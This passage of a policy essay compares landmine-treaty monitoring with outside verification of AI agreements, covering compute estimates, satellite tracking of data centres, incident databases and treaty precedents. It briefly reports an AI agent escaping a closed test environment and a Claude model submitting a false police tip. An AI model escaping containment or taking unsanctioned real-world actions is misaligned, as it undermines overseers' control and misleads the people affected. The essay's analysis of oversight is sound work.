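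Members were firmer about Ukraine, which did not attend. Abramson notes that in the final report they declared that no member can suspend the treaty or escape its duties that way, and asked Ukraine to keep engaging with them. Their declaration matters more than the Monitor's objection because they are the parties to the treaty and many of them support Ukraine in the war. Mine Action Review's *Clearing the Mines 2025 report reveals worst ever violations* (2025) describes the suspension as a grave breach. The members attached no penalty to their declaration, and none of this criticism changed Ukraine's position.

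The departures are also likely to bring new production. Finland, Lithuania and Poland indicated before they left that they would start making antipersonnel mines, and Polish officials had talked of a million mines for the borders with Russia and Belarus. The Monitor's 2025 list names 12 producers, all outside the treaty, but only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appeared to be actively making or developing the mines. Three new producers would raise that count from four to seven. Production is also harder to reverse than a change of policy, because it creates jobs and companies looking for export orders.

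### Two ways to read the exits

On a pessimistic reading, reporting and stigma restrain only states that feel safe. The five governments had attended the treaty's meetings regularly, voted for it at the UN and condemned Russian mine use. They knew what campaigners would say about them and still left within months of one another. While Finland was still a member, Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, an American think tank, called the first four withdrawal announcements an erosion of the norm.

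Norway is a problem for this reading because it belongs to NATO, borders Russia, and has stayed in the treaty. It also hosted the final negotiations in 1997 and has supported the ban ever since, so leaving would damage a reputation built over decades. That fits Petrova's finding about leadership. Lebanon is a similar case because it joined despite repeated fighting on its border with Israel, though it also has a lot of mined land and an interest in getting help to clear it. A serious threat evidently makes leaving more likely but not inevitable.

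A more hopeful reading is that the five showed respect for the obligation by ending it openly rather than staying in the treaty and quietly ordering mines. They gave notice, explained their reasons and waited the six months, during which the ban still applied to them. Even Ukraine looked for a legal form for its actions.

That is true, but openness also had practical advantages. A minefield deters an invader better if the invader knows about it. Democracies would also struggle to hide a programme that needs a budget, factories and trained soldiers. And a government can follow the exit clause because it respects treaties in general, even if it has no strong view on mines.

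The Monitor may still have influenced the way they left. A member that expects its violations to be exposed has more reason to withdraw than to cheat, and an open withdrawal does less harm to the treaty than a hidden violation because other members know which states are still bound. Ukraine's case fits this. Human Rights Watch and the UN documented its mine use, it promised an investigation, and two years later it declared the suspension. But the needs of the war also explain this sequence, and any effect would be modest, since mines injure people whether or not the state that laid them gave notice.

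What states do from now on will be better evidence than the withdrawals of whether the stigma against mines has survived. If the five states that withdrew store mines but never lay them in peacetime, some of the stigma has survived, but if their neighbours start buying mines too, it probably hasn't.

### What the Monitor did

The Monitor's researchers recorded each notification and its effective date, and compared the ministers' reasons with the earlier advice of their own armed forces. The comparison was probably their most useful contribution, because the earlier statements were scattered across local news sites and official pages in three countries. The researchers also continued to treat Ukraine as a full member, so the Monitor can still report Ukrainian mine use as a possible violation.

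The campaign tried to stop the five European states from withdrawing, but none of them reversed its decision. In June 2025 it lobbied delegates in Geneva and delivered a petition with more than 80,000 signatures. Tun Channareth, a Cambodian mine survivor who accepted the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize on the campaign's behalf, gave the treaty's president an appeal from 101 Nobel laureates (Human Rights Watch, *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty*, 2025). The three Baltic states gave notice ten days later. By October the campaign was also asking the five states not to make or use mines after they left the treaty. In an ICBL-CMC statement released with the Monitor's 2025 edition, its ban policy editor, Mark Hiznay, warned that clearing any land they mined could take decades.

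The Monitor can continue to report on all five, since it has always covered countries outside the treaty and needs no mandate from them. An official inspectorate would normally lose its access when a state left. But the Monitor does lose the yearly transparency reports, which give figures for stocks and training mines. Non-members can file these voluntarily but rarely do. Laos promised in November 2024 to submit its first since 2011. Without such reports from Finland or Poland, researchers will have to track the new mines using defence budgets, company announcements and the press.

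## What outsiders can see of compliance with AI agreements

Anyone monitoring an AI agreement would start in much the same position as researchers tracking new mines in Finland or Poland, because the companies that build the most capable models publish only what they choose. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, concedes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the world cannot currently see what happens inside companies like itself. Some kinds of promise would still be much easier to check than others.

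### What an agreement might contain

No treaty yet limits how powerful an AI model may be. Current laws, company promises and proposals suggest the following list.

| Commitment | Traces that reach the public | Which of the Monitor's methods would apply |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model | Data centres, permits, chip sales, occasional company figures | Comparing declarations with outside evidence; right of reply |
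| Limit on capability | Test results for released models, almost nothing for unreleased ones | Examining the object itself, as with a recovered mine |
| Limit on what computing power is used for | Company disclosures | Looking for figures that don't add up from year to year |
| Security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | A leak, if the thief publishes it | Questions after an accident, as in Nigeria |
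| Safety testing before release | Test reports and release dates | Chasing late reports; comparing each with the last |
| Incident reporting | News stories and complaints | Casualty counting |
| Ban on certain uses | Victims, products on sale, leaked contracts | Interviews, identification and attribution |

### Counting data centres from above

Outside monitoring is most developed for buildings. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research group compiles its public database of large AI data centres. Its staff learn of sites from news reports, company announcements or earlier images. They look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse. Because diesel generators pollute the air, local permits often give their number and size.

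The cooling equipment is the best clue to what is inside. Chips turn their electricity into heat, so the number and size of the fans on the roof indicate how much power the computers draw. Epoch AI worked out the relationship between fans and power from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. To get the number of chips, the researchers divide the total power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server's. If the chip type is unknown, they infer it from what the site's owner was buying about three months earlier.

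Epoch AI's researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each at one building on Google's site in Omaha. Their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. In tests against other evidence, the model's estimates were between 77 and 118 per cent of the reference figure. These results somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because the researchers had adjusted it using the same reference data. Epoch AI expects 80 per cent of its power estimates overall to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

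The method can also fail badly. Its first estimate for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin was 1.5 gigawatts, because the researchers had mistaken one type of cooling equipment for another. They caught the mistake because no building of that size could use so much power, but a 50 per cent error would have been much harder to notice.

As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. Most of the sites it lists are in the United States. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, and many sites under 100 megawatts probably go unnoticed.

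Satellite images can't show the chips inside a building, but they are useful for checking what companies announce. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of two sites, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis, with official timelines, permits and company publications. It found discrepancies and concluded that nobody should rely on the official material alone. Commercial images cost between about $15 and several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so a small organisation could afford them for a list of known sites.

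### From a building to a training run

Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* credits the whole Omaha site with computing power equal to 199,000 H100s, a common Nvidia chip, and 237 megawatts for its computing equipment. It lists the user as Google DeepMind, marked "speculative". Those figures are enough for a rough calculation of how quickly such a site could reach a compute limit:

training compute = number of chips × top speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × time

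An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 8-bit arithmetic that Epoch AI believes most leading developers train with. Assuming the site ran at 40 per cent of its top speed, it would reach 10²⁶ operations in just over a week and twelve times that in 90 days. So the images can show that the owner was able to break a limit of 10²⁶, as the owner of any site this large could. They can't show whether the chips spent those 90 days training one model, running hundreds of small experiments or answering customers' questions.

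By the same calculation, a developer willing to wait 90 days could reach 10²⁶ operations with about 16,000 H100s. At Omaha's ratio of power to chips, that would take roughly 19 megawatts. Slower 16-bit arithmetic would raise that to about 39 megawatts. The Federation of American Scientists studied only sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts because smaller ones may be in ordinary buildings. A company could therefore break the limit in a building that satellite analysts would have no reason to examine.

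A limit on what computing power is used for would be even harder to observe. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a 15 per cent cap on the share of a company's computing power that goes into making models more capable. In its sample disclosure, that share is 64 per cent. From above, a data centre running research experiments looks the same as one serving customers, so the proposal relies on an independent auditor to check what each company discloses.

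### A fourfold error at a limit of 10²⁶

Outsiders can't identify individual training runs by observing buildings, so analysts have to estimate how much compute a model's training used. If a developer publishes the size of the model and of its training data, a standard formula gives a reasonable estimate. Many leading developers publish neither. Epoch AI estimated from benchmark scores that training Claude 3 Opus took 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, and labelled the estimate "low-precision". The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵, so an overestimate of 60 per cent would be enough to wrongly place the model above it.

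Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave outsiders a rare chance to check such estimates in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He added that public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high. The 10²⁶ figure covers the later stages of training as well as the first, according to a clarification that backslashN relayed on the forum LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

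In reply to that post, the analyst Vladimir Nesov reworked an earlier guess of 3 × 10²⁶ operations for the Claude Opus 4 models, supposing that the true number was four times lower. If an agreement had set its limit at 10²⁶ operations and a civil-society monitor had adopted the first guess, the monitor would have accused Anthropic of using three times the permitted compute. Under Nesov's supposition, the true figure would have been 7.5 × 10²⁵, a quarter below the limit.

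If estimates run four times too high, every model trained with between 2.5 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations will look like a violation. Many of the year's Claude models may well fall in that range, and the false findings about them would be the monitor's most prominent because they concern a leading company.

Dividing every estimate by four would not solve the problem. If the estimate for another company were already right, the correction would reduce a true 3 × 10²⁶ to 7.5 × 10²⁵ and clear a developer that had used three times the limit. The error probably also varies systematically between companies. When analysts infer compute from benchmark scores, they overestimate it for developers with unusually efficient methods and underestimate it for wasteful ones, so a monitor using this method would tend to accuse efficient companies and miss violations by wasteful ones.

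According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that it cannot see their data. The error also changes with time. Nesov guessed that training methods introduced in 2026 gave about a threefold gain, so an analyst unaware of them would overestimate by the same factor.

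The safest rule would be to publish a range and report a violation only when the whole range lies above the limit. If the truth could be four times higher or lower than the estimate, the estimate would have to exceed 4 × 10²⁶. This rule protects innocent companies but can miss large violations. A developer at three times the limit would go unreported even if the monitor estimated its compute perfectly, and so would one at fifteen times the limit if the estimate were four times too low.

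Like Turkmenistan's suspicious figure for its training mines, an outside estimate therefore justifies asking questions but is a poor basis for finding a violation. A company could answer a letter of inquiry with its training logs, though someone would still have to check that they were complete.

Some outside figures may still be right despite Anthropic's disclosure. Four days earlier, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had argued against a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he put leading models at roughly 10²⁷. That is at least ten times what most of the 2026 Claude models used, but Sacks was describing the leading models. As Nesov pointed out, Anthropic's statement about most of its models is consistent with its strongest ones having used more than 10²⁶, though outsiders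 don't know which models are the exceptions.

Plan A, a proposed international agreement, assumes that governments can safely publish advances in training methods because they will monitor every cluster of chips large enough to exploit them. Some of the forum's readers concluded that if frontier models need less compute than Plan A assumes, smaller, unmonitored clusters will become dangerous sooner. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. He estimated that a model as strong as Claude Fable 5.0 would still take about 10²⁶ operations, even with the new methods. Both points can be true, because 10²⁶ operations is a lot of computing for an ordinary company, but a single 19-megawatt building could handle it.

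McCandlish proposes lowering the regulatory threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP so that it covers more of the models that matter. That seems sensible for a rule about who must file reports. But if outsiders had to police it as a limit, they could hardly detect a breach, because 1,600 H100s drawing about two megawatts could reach it in 90 days. They would also have many models to check, since Epoch AI projects tens to hundreds even above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030.

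### Limits based on perplexity

Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported that Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI had proposed a different yardstick, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For each successive piece of a text, the model assigns a probability to what actually comes next. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of these probabilities, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the right continuation a probability of one in five has a perplexity of five, and a better model has a lower perplexity.

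Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, backed the idea a week later. Under their plan, companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that Altman and Brockman did not propose a first limit, name anyone to check compliance, or set a penalty for breaking the rules.

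An outsider could not check compliance with a limit on loss. Kaplan explains that loss describes the raw model, before the reinforcement learning that teaches it to write code or act as an assistant, and the public normally gets only the finished product. Each company also measures loss on its own private text and in its own units, so an outsider can compare the shapes of two companies' curves but not their heights. A common limit would require a common test text, kept secret so that no company could train on it and lower its score.

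Even an accurate measurement of a model's loss might not show the agreement's members how capable the model is. In figures collected by Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss of about 0.876 but scores only 137. A limit set at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also warns that such a limit could push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, which may be less safe.

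A limit on the capability of finished models is easier to monitor, because anyone can buy access to a released model and test it. Other people can then repeat the test, whereas a researcher cannot repeat a test on a mine that has exploded. Outsiders cannot test unreleased models this way. Kaplan's charts include three internal models, from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the last of them scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released. Outsiders would have had nothing to test if the company had not chosen to publish those points.

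Outsiders may also be unable to confirm that a company has paused training. OpenAI says it stopped training and testing its most capable models in September after an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment. Anthropic says it delayed training its next model by six weeks in November. Both statements are believable, but a company that pauses training can switch the chips to other work, so even someone monitoring its electricity use might see no change.

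### Test reports, scorecards and stolen weights

Promises to test a model before release most resemble the transparency reports that the Monitor already checks. Several companies have published safety frameworks. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, the developer names in advance the capabilities that would pose an intolerable risk without safeguards, such as helping people with basic training to build a biological weapon, and commits to assessing its models for them. In one such assessment, novices carry out a simulated version of the key steps, with and without the model, to measure how much it helps them.

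An outsider can check whether a report exists, when it appeared and whether it covers the dangers that the framework names. Such checks catch some lapses. In April 2025 the news site TechCrunch reported, in *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports*, that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report. Google replied that it considered the release experimental, and published a report later that month. The article resembles the Monitor's lists of states with overdue reports, and Google's reply shows why an agreement should define "release".

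Outsiders may not be able to judge whether the tests were any good. The evaluation group METR reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report in early 2026, with access to a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relies substantially on evidence that is not public, including internal test suites. A reader without METR's access would have to take that evidence on trust.

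Commentators can still find weaknesses in what companies publish. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi agreed with Anthropic's decision to release that model under its existing safeguards. But he thought the process behind the decision was breaking down and not on track to give reliable answers for the next generation. Because he relied on the company's own document, his informed judgement is better evidence about the company's reasoning than about its tests.

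Scorecards have the same limit. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asks outside experts to grade companies for its *AI Safety Index*. Anthropic received the best grade in the summer 2025 edition, a C+. The grades make companies easy to compare and may embarrass the worst performers. But there seems to be no study of how accurately they predict what companies do, and a firm that publishes a good policy and ignores it could score higher than a careful firm that publishes little.

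Broken security promises leave the fewest traces for outsiders to find. In March 2023 somebody posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online, about a week after Meta had begun sharing them with approved researchers. That leak was obvious because the person wanted others to have the files. A foreign intelligence service would keep its copy secret, and the company might not notice the theft because copying leaves the original in place. An outside monitor could record known thefts and read security audits, but a year without reported thefts would be very weak evidence that none had occurred.

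### Incidents that nobody recognises

The AI Incident Database is the closest equivalent to the Monitor's casualty records. It is a public collection built mainly from news reports that users submit and editors review. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs another database that scans the news automatically. Both miss some incidents and count others more than once, as happens when mine casualties are counted from newspapers.

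They may also fail to notice an incident, which is rarely a problem with mines. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, and the police system treated it as spam. Anthropic later disclosed the tip and other unintended actions by its models on real websites, and *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, October 2026) covered the case. Detecting and reporting the tip took two months, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

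The police had the tip from the first day, but bad tips are common and they had no reason to think that an AI model had written this one. Only Anthropic's records connected it to Claude, and Anthropic did not notice for weeks. Someone who steps on a mine knows roughly what happened, as does the doctor who treats the wound, but someone who receives a false message, a rejected application or a strange payment may never learn that an AI system was responsible.

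An incident database gives a minimum, like the Monitor's casualty total, but its shortfall could be far larger than the Monitor's. Comparing two independent lists would help with mine casualties, but the method works only if some incidents appear on both. The Philadelphia tip was not on any list until the company found it.

A monitor also risks punishing honesty. Anthropic looked worse in October than a company that had the same problem and searched less carefully. Colombia similarly reports over a thousand incidents of mine use a year because its officials record them. A monitor should therefore publish each company's incident count alongside its method of looking for incidents, and question a very low count from a large company.

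A legal duty to report helps only if it covers the incident. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, gives developers 15 days to tell the state about "critical" safety incidents. A false tip that harmed nobody probably wouldn't qualify. The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and McCandlish said that relying on this threshold had already left one incident involving the model-sharing company Hugging Face outside regulation.

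Some banned uses of AI would be much easier for outsiders to detect than others. If an agreement forbade apps that undress people in photographs, researchers could look for them in app stores and interview victims, much as the Monitor's researchers do. A ban on AI that selects military targets would be closer to the hardest cases of mine use, because the evidence would be in a war zone and an army would hold the logs. Attribution may be harder than it is for mines, since mine fragments often carry a factory mark and AI-generated text usually has no equivalent. If a model's weights are public, anyone can run it privately, and its developer will have no record of that use.

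### Employees who speak up

Outsiders' best source on most of what happens inside an AI company's buildings is someone who works there. One engineer with access to a training log could settle a question about compute that years of satellite images would leave open. Training a frontier model takes many people, some of whom are publicly worried about the technology, so a company that secretly committed a large violation would risk having an employee reveal it.

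Companies can discourage employees from speaking out. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, with their shares at stake. OpenAI dropped the practice after the story. SB 53 now protects some employees who report serious dangers, mainly those whose job is to deal with such risks. An engineer elsewhere in the company who noticed an oversized training run might not be covered.

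A whistleblower is still one person, who may have misunderstood a project or have a grievance. The Monitor's practice of seeking a second source and asking the accused to reply would apply here too, but in a small team, the question put to the company can reveal who talked. The Monitor can protect villagers in Myanmar more easily, because they can give useful evidence without naming their community. Nobody can count on whistleblowers to come forward, so a lack of reports is weak evidence that a company has complied.

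### What governments keep to themselves

Governments may hold much of the missing information and refuse to share it. In June 2026 an American executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) reports that the Commerce Department then used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. It also reports that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

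Outsiders could see the models disappear and come back, but not what standard the government had applied, whether Anthropic had changed anything, or whether a competitor would have been treated the same way. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, November 2026). Some secrecy about test results is reasonable, because a detailed account of how a model helps with weapons would be dangerous, but it is harder to see why the procedure's rules should be secret. Uganda's unpublished inquiry into mine use left outsiders in a similar position.

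Military and intelligence projects would be even harder to observe. They have no customers to complain and no product to test, and their staff risk prison for talking. Civil-society monitoring would work best in countries with public permits, a free press and legal protection for employees. The monitor's findings would therefore make American companies appear to be the main violators unless it said clearly where it could not look. Verified claims about cluster munitions have a similar bias, because they come mostly from places investigators can reach.

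### How AI compares with mines

Training an AI model and keeping it on a company's own servers is more like stockpiling mines than using them. The Monitor is strong on use, because mines injure people where others can see it, but it has always been weak on stockpiles. Libya deceived everyone about its stockpile for years, and Nigeria's mines came to light because a depot exploded. The Monitor's old estimate of 110 million mines in China was at least 22 times the number China later gave, a much bigger gap than the fourfold error supposed for Claude.

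AI is in some ways easier for outsiders to monitor than landmines. A handful of companies build the most capable models, whereas over a hundred countries once had mines in their arsenals. The largest data centres are enormous and need permits, and thousands of people work for the companies that use them. Anyone can pay to test a released model, while the Monitor has never been able to get a sample mine from a government's current stock.

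The disadvantages are more serious. A mine can remain in the ground as evidence for decades, but the record of what a model did is usually stored on the developer's computers, where the developer can delete it. Mine technology has also changed slowly, so a researcher's knowledge of types and factory marks stays useful, whereas a method for estimating training compute can go out of date in a year.

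Outsiders can also check compliance with some kinds of rules more easily than others. The Mine Ban Treaty is a total ban, whereas a limit of 10²⁶ operations allows computing up to that amount, and outsiders can estimate the amount used only within a wide range. A rule that companies must publish a model's test report before releasing the model would be much closer to the mine ban, because a single release without a report would break it and anyone could compare the dates of the report and the release.

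## Writing a civil-society monitor into an AI agreement

Outsiders can check without permission whether a test report is dated before a model's release, but they need a right of access to read a training log. The Mine Ban Treaty gives the Monitor no such right, and no right to have its questions answered. The treaty's preamble recognises the efforts of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, and Article 11 allows members to invite relevant non-governmental organisations (NGOs) to their meetings as observers. The drafters of an AI agreement could give a civil-society monitor both rights, and several other agreements provide some evidence of how a role written into the text works in practice.

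### What the Monitor gained and lost without a mandate

Governments never gave the Monitor a mandate, so they cannot withdraw or narrow one. The campaign could pick its own researchers, cover countries outside the treaty and take on cluster munitions. An official body would have needed the members' agreement for each decision.

The drawbacks were that donors can cut off the Monitor's income and that its powers are weak. Uganda, for example, could promise an inquiry and then keep the result secret.

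It is less clear how much a written role in this treaty would have added. Thailand had a right to a formal answer from Cambodia, and the answer settled nothing. The value of a right to ask questions depends on what happens after an evasive reply, so anyone drafting a role for a monitor has to specify that too.

### Complaints from the public

The Aarhus Convention of 1998, a mainly European treaty, gives people rights to environmental information, a say in decisions and access to the courts. Article 15 requires member states to set up compliance arrangements that "allow for appropriate public involvement". In 2002 they created a compliance committee of independent experts and let anyone complain to it about a member state. Environmental organisations can nominate candidates, but governments elect the members. Once the committee forwards a complaint, the government has five months to reply.

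The public has sent in around 200 complaints, while governments have made only a handful of formal submissions about compliance. The Mine Ban Treaty's members were just as reluctant to accuse one another, and that treaty did not allow anyone else to file a formal complaint.

Some of the complaints helped change the law. In 2010 the committee found that going to court over the environment cost too much in England and Wales. Three years later the government capped what a losing claimant would normally have to pay at £5,000 for an individual and £10,000 for an organisation. Proceedings at the European Court of Justice also contributed to the change.

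A powerful member can still resist for a long time. ClientEarth, an environmental law charity, complained in 2008 that organisations could hardly ever challenge EU decisions in the EU's own courts. The committee found against the EU in 2017, but when the members met, the EU would not accept their endorsing the finding as they usually do. The members decide by consensus, so they postponed the matter for four years. The EU amended its rules in October 2021, just before they met again.

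In 2021 Belarus dissolved Ecohome, an environmental group that had used the complaints procedure. The other members suspended Belarus's special rights under the convention from February 2022, and Belarus left the convention that October. Also in 2022, members elected a special rapporteur to act quickly for people whom governments punish for using their Aarhus rights. Employees who report on an AI company would need a similar safeguard from the first day of an AI agreement.

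### Seats for disability groups, conservationists and diamond campaigners

Article 33 of the UN disability rights convention of 2006 requires each member to have an independent domestic body that monitors the convention. Disabled people and their organisations must "be involved and participate fully in the monitoring process". The EU, which has joined the convention in its own right, gave the European Disability Forum a place in its monitoring framework alongside the European Parliament and the EU's ombudsman. The European Commission was also part of the framework until 2015, when the UN's disability committee objected that the Commission was monitoring its own work.

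A separate protocol lets that UN committee open an inquiry when it receives reliable information about grave or systematic violations, and anyone can supply the information. Disabled people's groups in Britain asked for an inquiry into cuts to benefits and social care. In its first inquiry of this kind, the committee visited in October 2015 and concluded a year later that there had been grave or systematic violations. The British government rejected the findings, which the committee cannot enforce. Still, a few campaign groups had obtained an official investigation of a rich and well-connected state, which the landmine campaign has never managed.

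The World Heritage Convention of 1972 goes further and names its experts. Articles 8, 13 and 14 give an advisory role to three bodies: ICOMOS, an association of conservation professionals; IUCN, a conservation union with both governments and NGOs as members; and ICCROM, an intergovernmental centre in Rome. They assess proposed sites and report on threats to existing ones. The governments on the World Heritage Committee often overrule them. In 2021 the committee considered a draft decision to put the Great Barrier Reef on its list of sites in danger. Australia lobbied hard against this, and the committee postponed the listing. The advice was public, so readers could see that the committee had departed from it, but the experts' role in the treaty gave them no control over the decision.

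The least encouraging precedent is the Kimberley Process, which has certified rough diamonds since 2003 to stop rebel groups from funding wars with them. It is a political arrangement that governments apply through their own laws. Governments are the participants and decide by consensus. Civil society and the diamond industry attend as observers and usually have a member on the teams that visit producing countries.

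In 2009 one such team reported serious violence by Zimbabwean security forces in the Marange diamond fields. The scheme defines conflict diamonds as those that finance rebels, so abuses by a government's soldiers fell largely outside that definition. In June 2010 Zimbabwe arrested Farai Maguwu, a local researcher, shortly after he met the Kimberley Process monitor, and held him for more than five weeks. The NGOs walked out of a meeting in 2011 over Marange, and Global Witness, which had helped to found the scheme, left that December. The remaining coalition boycotted the process in 2016 while the United Arab Emirates chaired it. Another founding group, by then called IMPACT, left in 2017.

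These groups took part, but any single government could block their requests, and their presence made the certificates look more trustworthy than the groups believed they were. They could withdraw that credibility only by leaving, which also ended their access.

### Monitors built on the same pattern

Other campaigns have copied the Monitor without a treaty role, but with less success. The BioWeapons Prevention Project, a network of NGOs founded in the early 2000s, began an annual *BioWeapons Monitor* in 2010. The publication covered only some countries and seems to have stopped after its 2014 edition.

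Money was probably part of the problem, but biological weapons are also much harder to monitor. Hunger and Zmorzynska (2011), in *Verifying and Demonstrating Compliance with the BTWC*, explain that the same equipment and microbes can be used for both medicine and weapons, so a monitor has to establish what a government intends to do with them. It can usually report only that it has seen no sign of a violation so far. Hunger and Zmorzynska could name only two NGOs that had concentrated on verification of the biological weapons treaty in the decade after official talks on it collapsed in 2001. Very few people could have staffed a network like the Monitor's, and it is hard to raise money for a report that finds nothing year after year.

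Norwegian People's Aid, one of the Monitor's founders, has published the *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor* since 2018. It assesses every state, including those that have not joined, against the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed state has joined, so the most serious conduct the publication describes does not break any promise those states made.

The *ATT Monitor*, which the Control Arms coalition launched for the Arms Trade Treaty, published its first full report in 2015. It relies on governments' yearly reports on arms exports and imports, but treaty members may keep those reports off the public website, and a growing share have done so. The drafters of an AI agreement could avoid this by making reports public unless a listed exception applies.

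### The case against recognition

Kenneth Anderson, a law professor who had earlier run Human Rights Watch's arms programme, supported the landmine ban but not the claims people made for the campaign behind it. In *The Ottawa Convention Banning Landmines* (2000), he objected to the idea that international NGOs represent the people of the world, since nobody elects them and they talk mostly to officials and other professionals much like themselves. He argued that NGOs gain status when international organisations recognise them, and that those organisations, which have no voters of their own, gain from the approval of "civil society", so the two endorse each other without involving the public.

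Anderson's criticism is stronger against the campaign than against the Monitor. A report that somebody laid a mine in a field near Izium can be true even if nobody elected the person who wrote it, and others can check the evidence. But recognizing a monitor in the agreement would strengthen his objection, because a monitor that can compel an answer exercises public power. The Aarhus solution seems best here because it lets anyone complain, so the drafters don't have to decide who speaks for the public. A committee answerable to governments still makes the finding.

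A more practical doubt is whether NGOs can do the work. Andreas Persbo, then head of the verification centre VERTIC, examined what they can contribute in *The Role of Non-governmental Organizations in the Verification of International Agreements* (2010). NGOs can collect and analyse open information, but they depend on states for access to sensitive sites. Some access is conceivable even there. In 2009 VERTIC observed an exercise in which British and Norwegian teams practised checking that a nuclear warhead had been dismantled. The teams used a mock weapon, so no real secret was at risk, and this was roughly the most access that states had been willing to allow.

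Accreditation also lets governments keep out groups they dislike. NGOs that want formal status at the UN's Economic and Social Council must first go through a committee of 19 governments. The International Dalit Solidarity Network, which works against caste discrimination, applied in 2008 and received its status in December 2022, after India had sent it more than a hundred written questions. An AI agreement could prevent this by setting a deadline for objections, limiting them to a short list of grounds, and allowing appeals to somebody other than the governments.

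Critics of AI evaluators worry more about capture than about vetoes. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR, a non-profit evaluation group, discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR from reviewing Anthropic. Gyges also objects that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

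The point about revocable access is correct, and a legal right of access would fix the problem. The social ties are harder to address because the people who understand frontier models have mostly worked or studied together. Requiring disclosure and a waiting period before an evaluator can take a job at the company would help, as would more than one monitor.

Companies also have some reason to fear for their secrets. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March. In May, attackers tried and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses. A monitor that reads logs on the company's premises and takes no copies away is a much less attractive target. Checking a compute limit also requires very little secret material, since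 a rival couldn't repeat a training run just from knowing its total number of operations.

### What European law provides for AI

In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature. The convention is the first binding international treaty on AI, and it requires parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it. By the autumn of 2025 more than a dozen had signed, including the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States, but too few had ratified to bring it into force.

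Even in force, the convention would be of little use to a monitor. Members report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. Each must also have an independent oversight mechanism at home. The Conference is supposed to encourage cooperation with "relevant stakeholders", with public hearings where appropriate, but an NGO has no right to file a complaint or get an answer. The convention sets no limit on training compute, leaves out national defence and lets members exempt national security. For private companies, each member can either apply the convention's principles or take other suitable measures.

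The EU's AI Act comes closer to letting outsiders prompt an investigation. Under Article 90, a panel of independent scientists can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the law's systemic-risk category. The law presumes that a model belongs in that category if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. After an alert, the Commission can demand documents and evaluate the model. The Commission also chooses the scientists, so they are not a civil-society monitor, and a campaign group with good evidence would have to persuade the panel to act. But the drafters of an AI agreement could copy the mechanism and let more groups use it.

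### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

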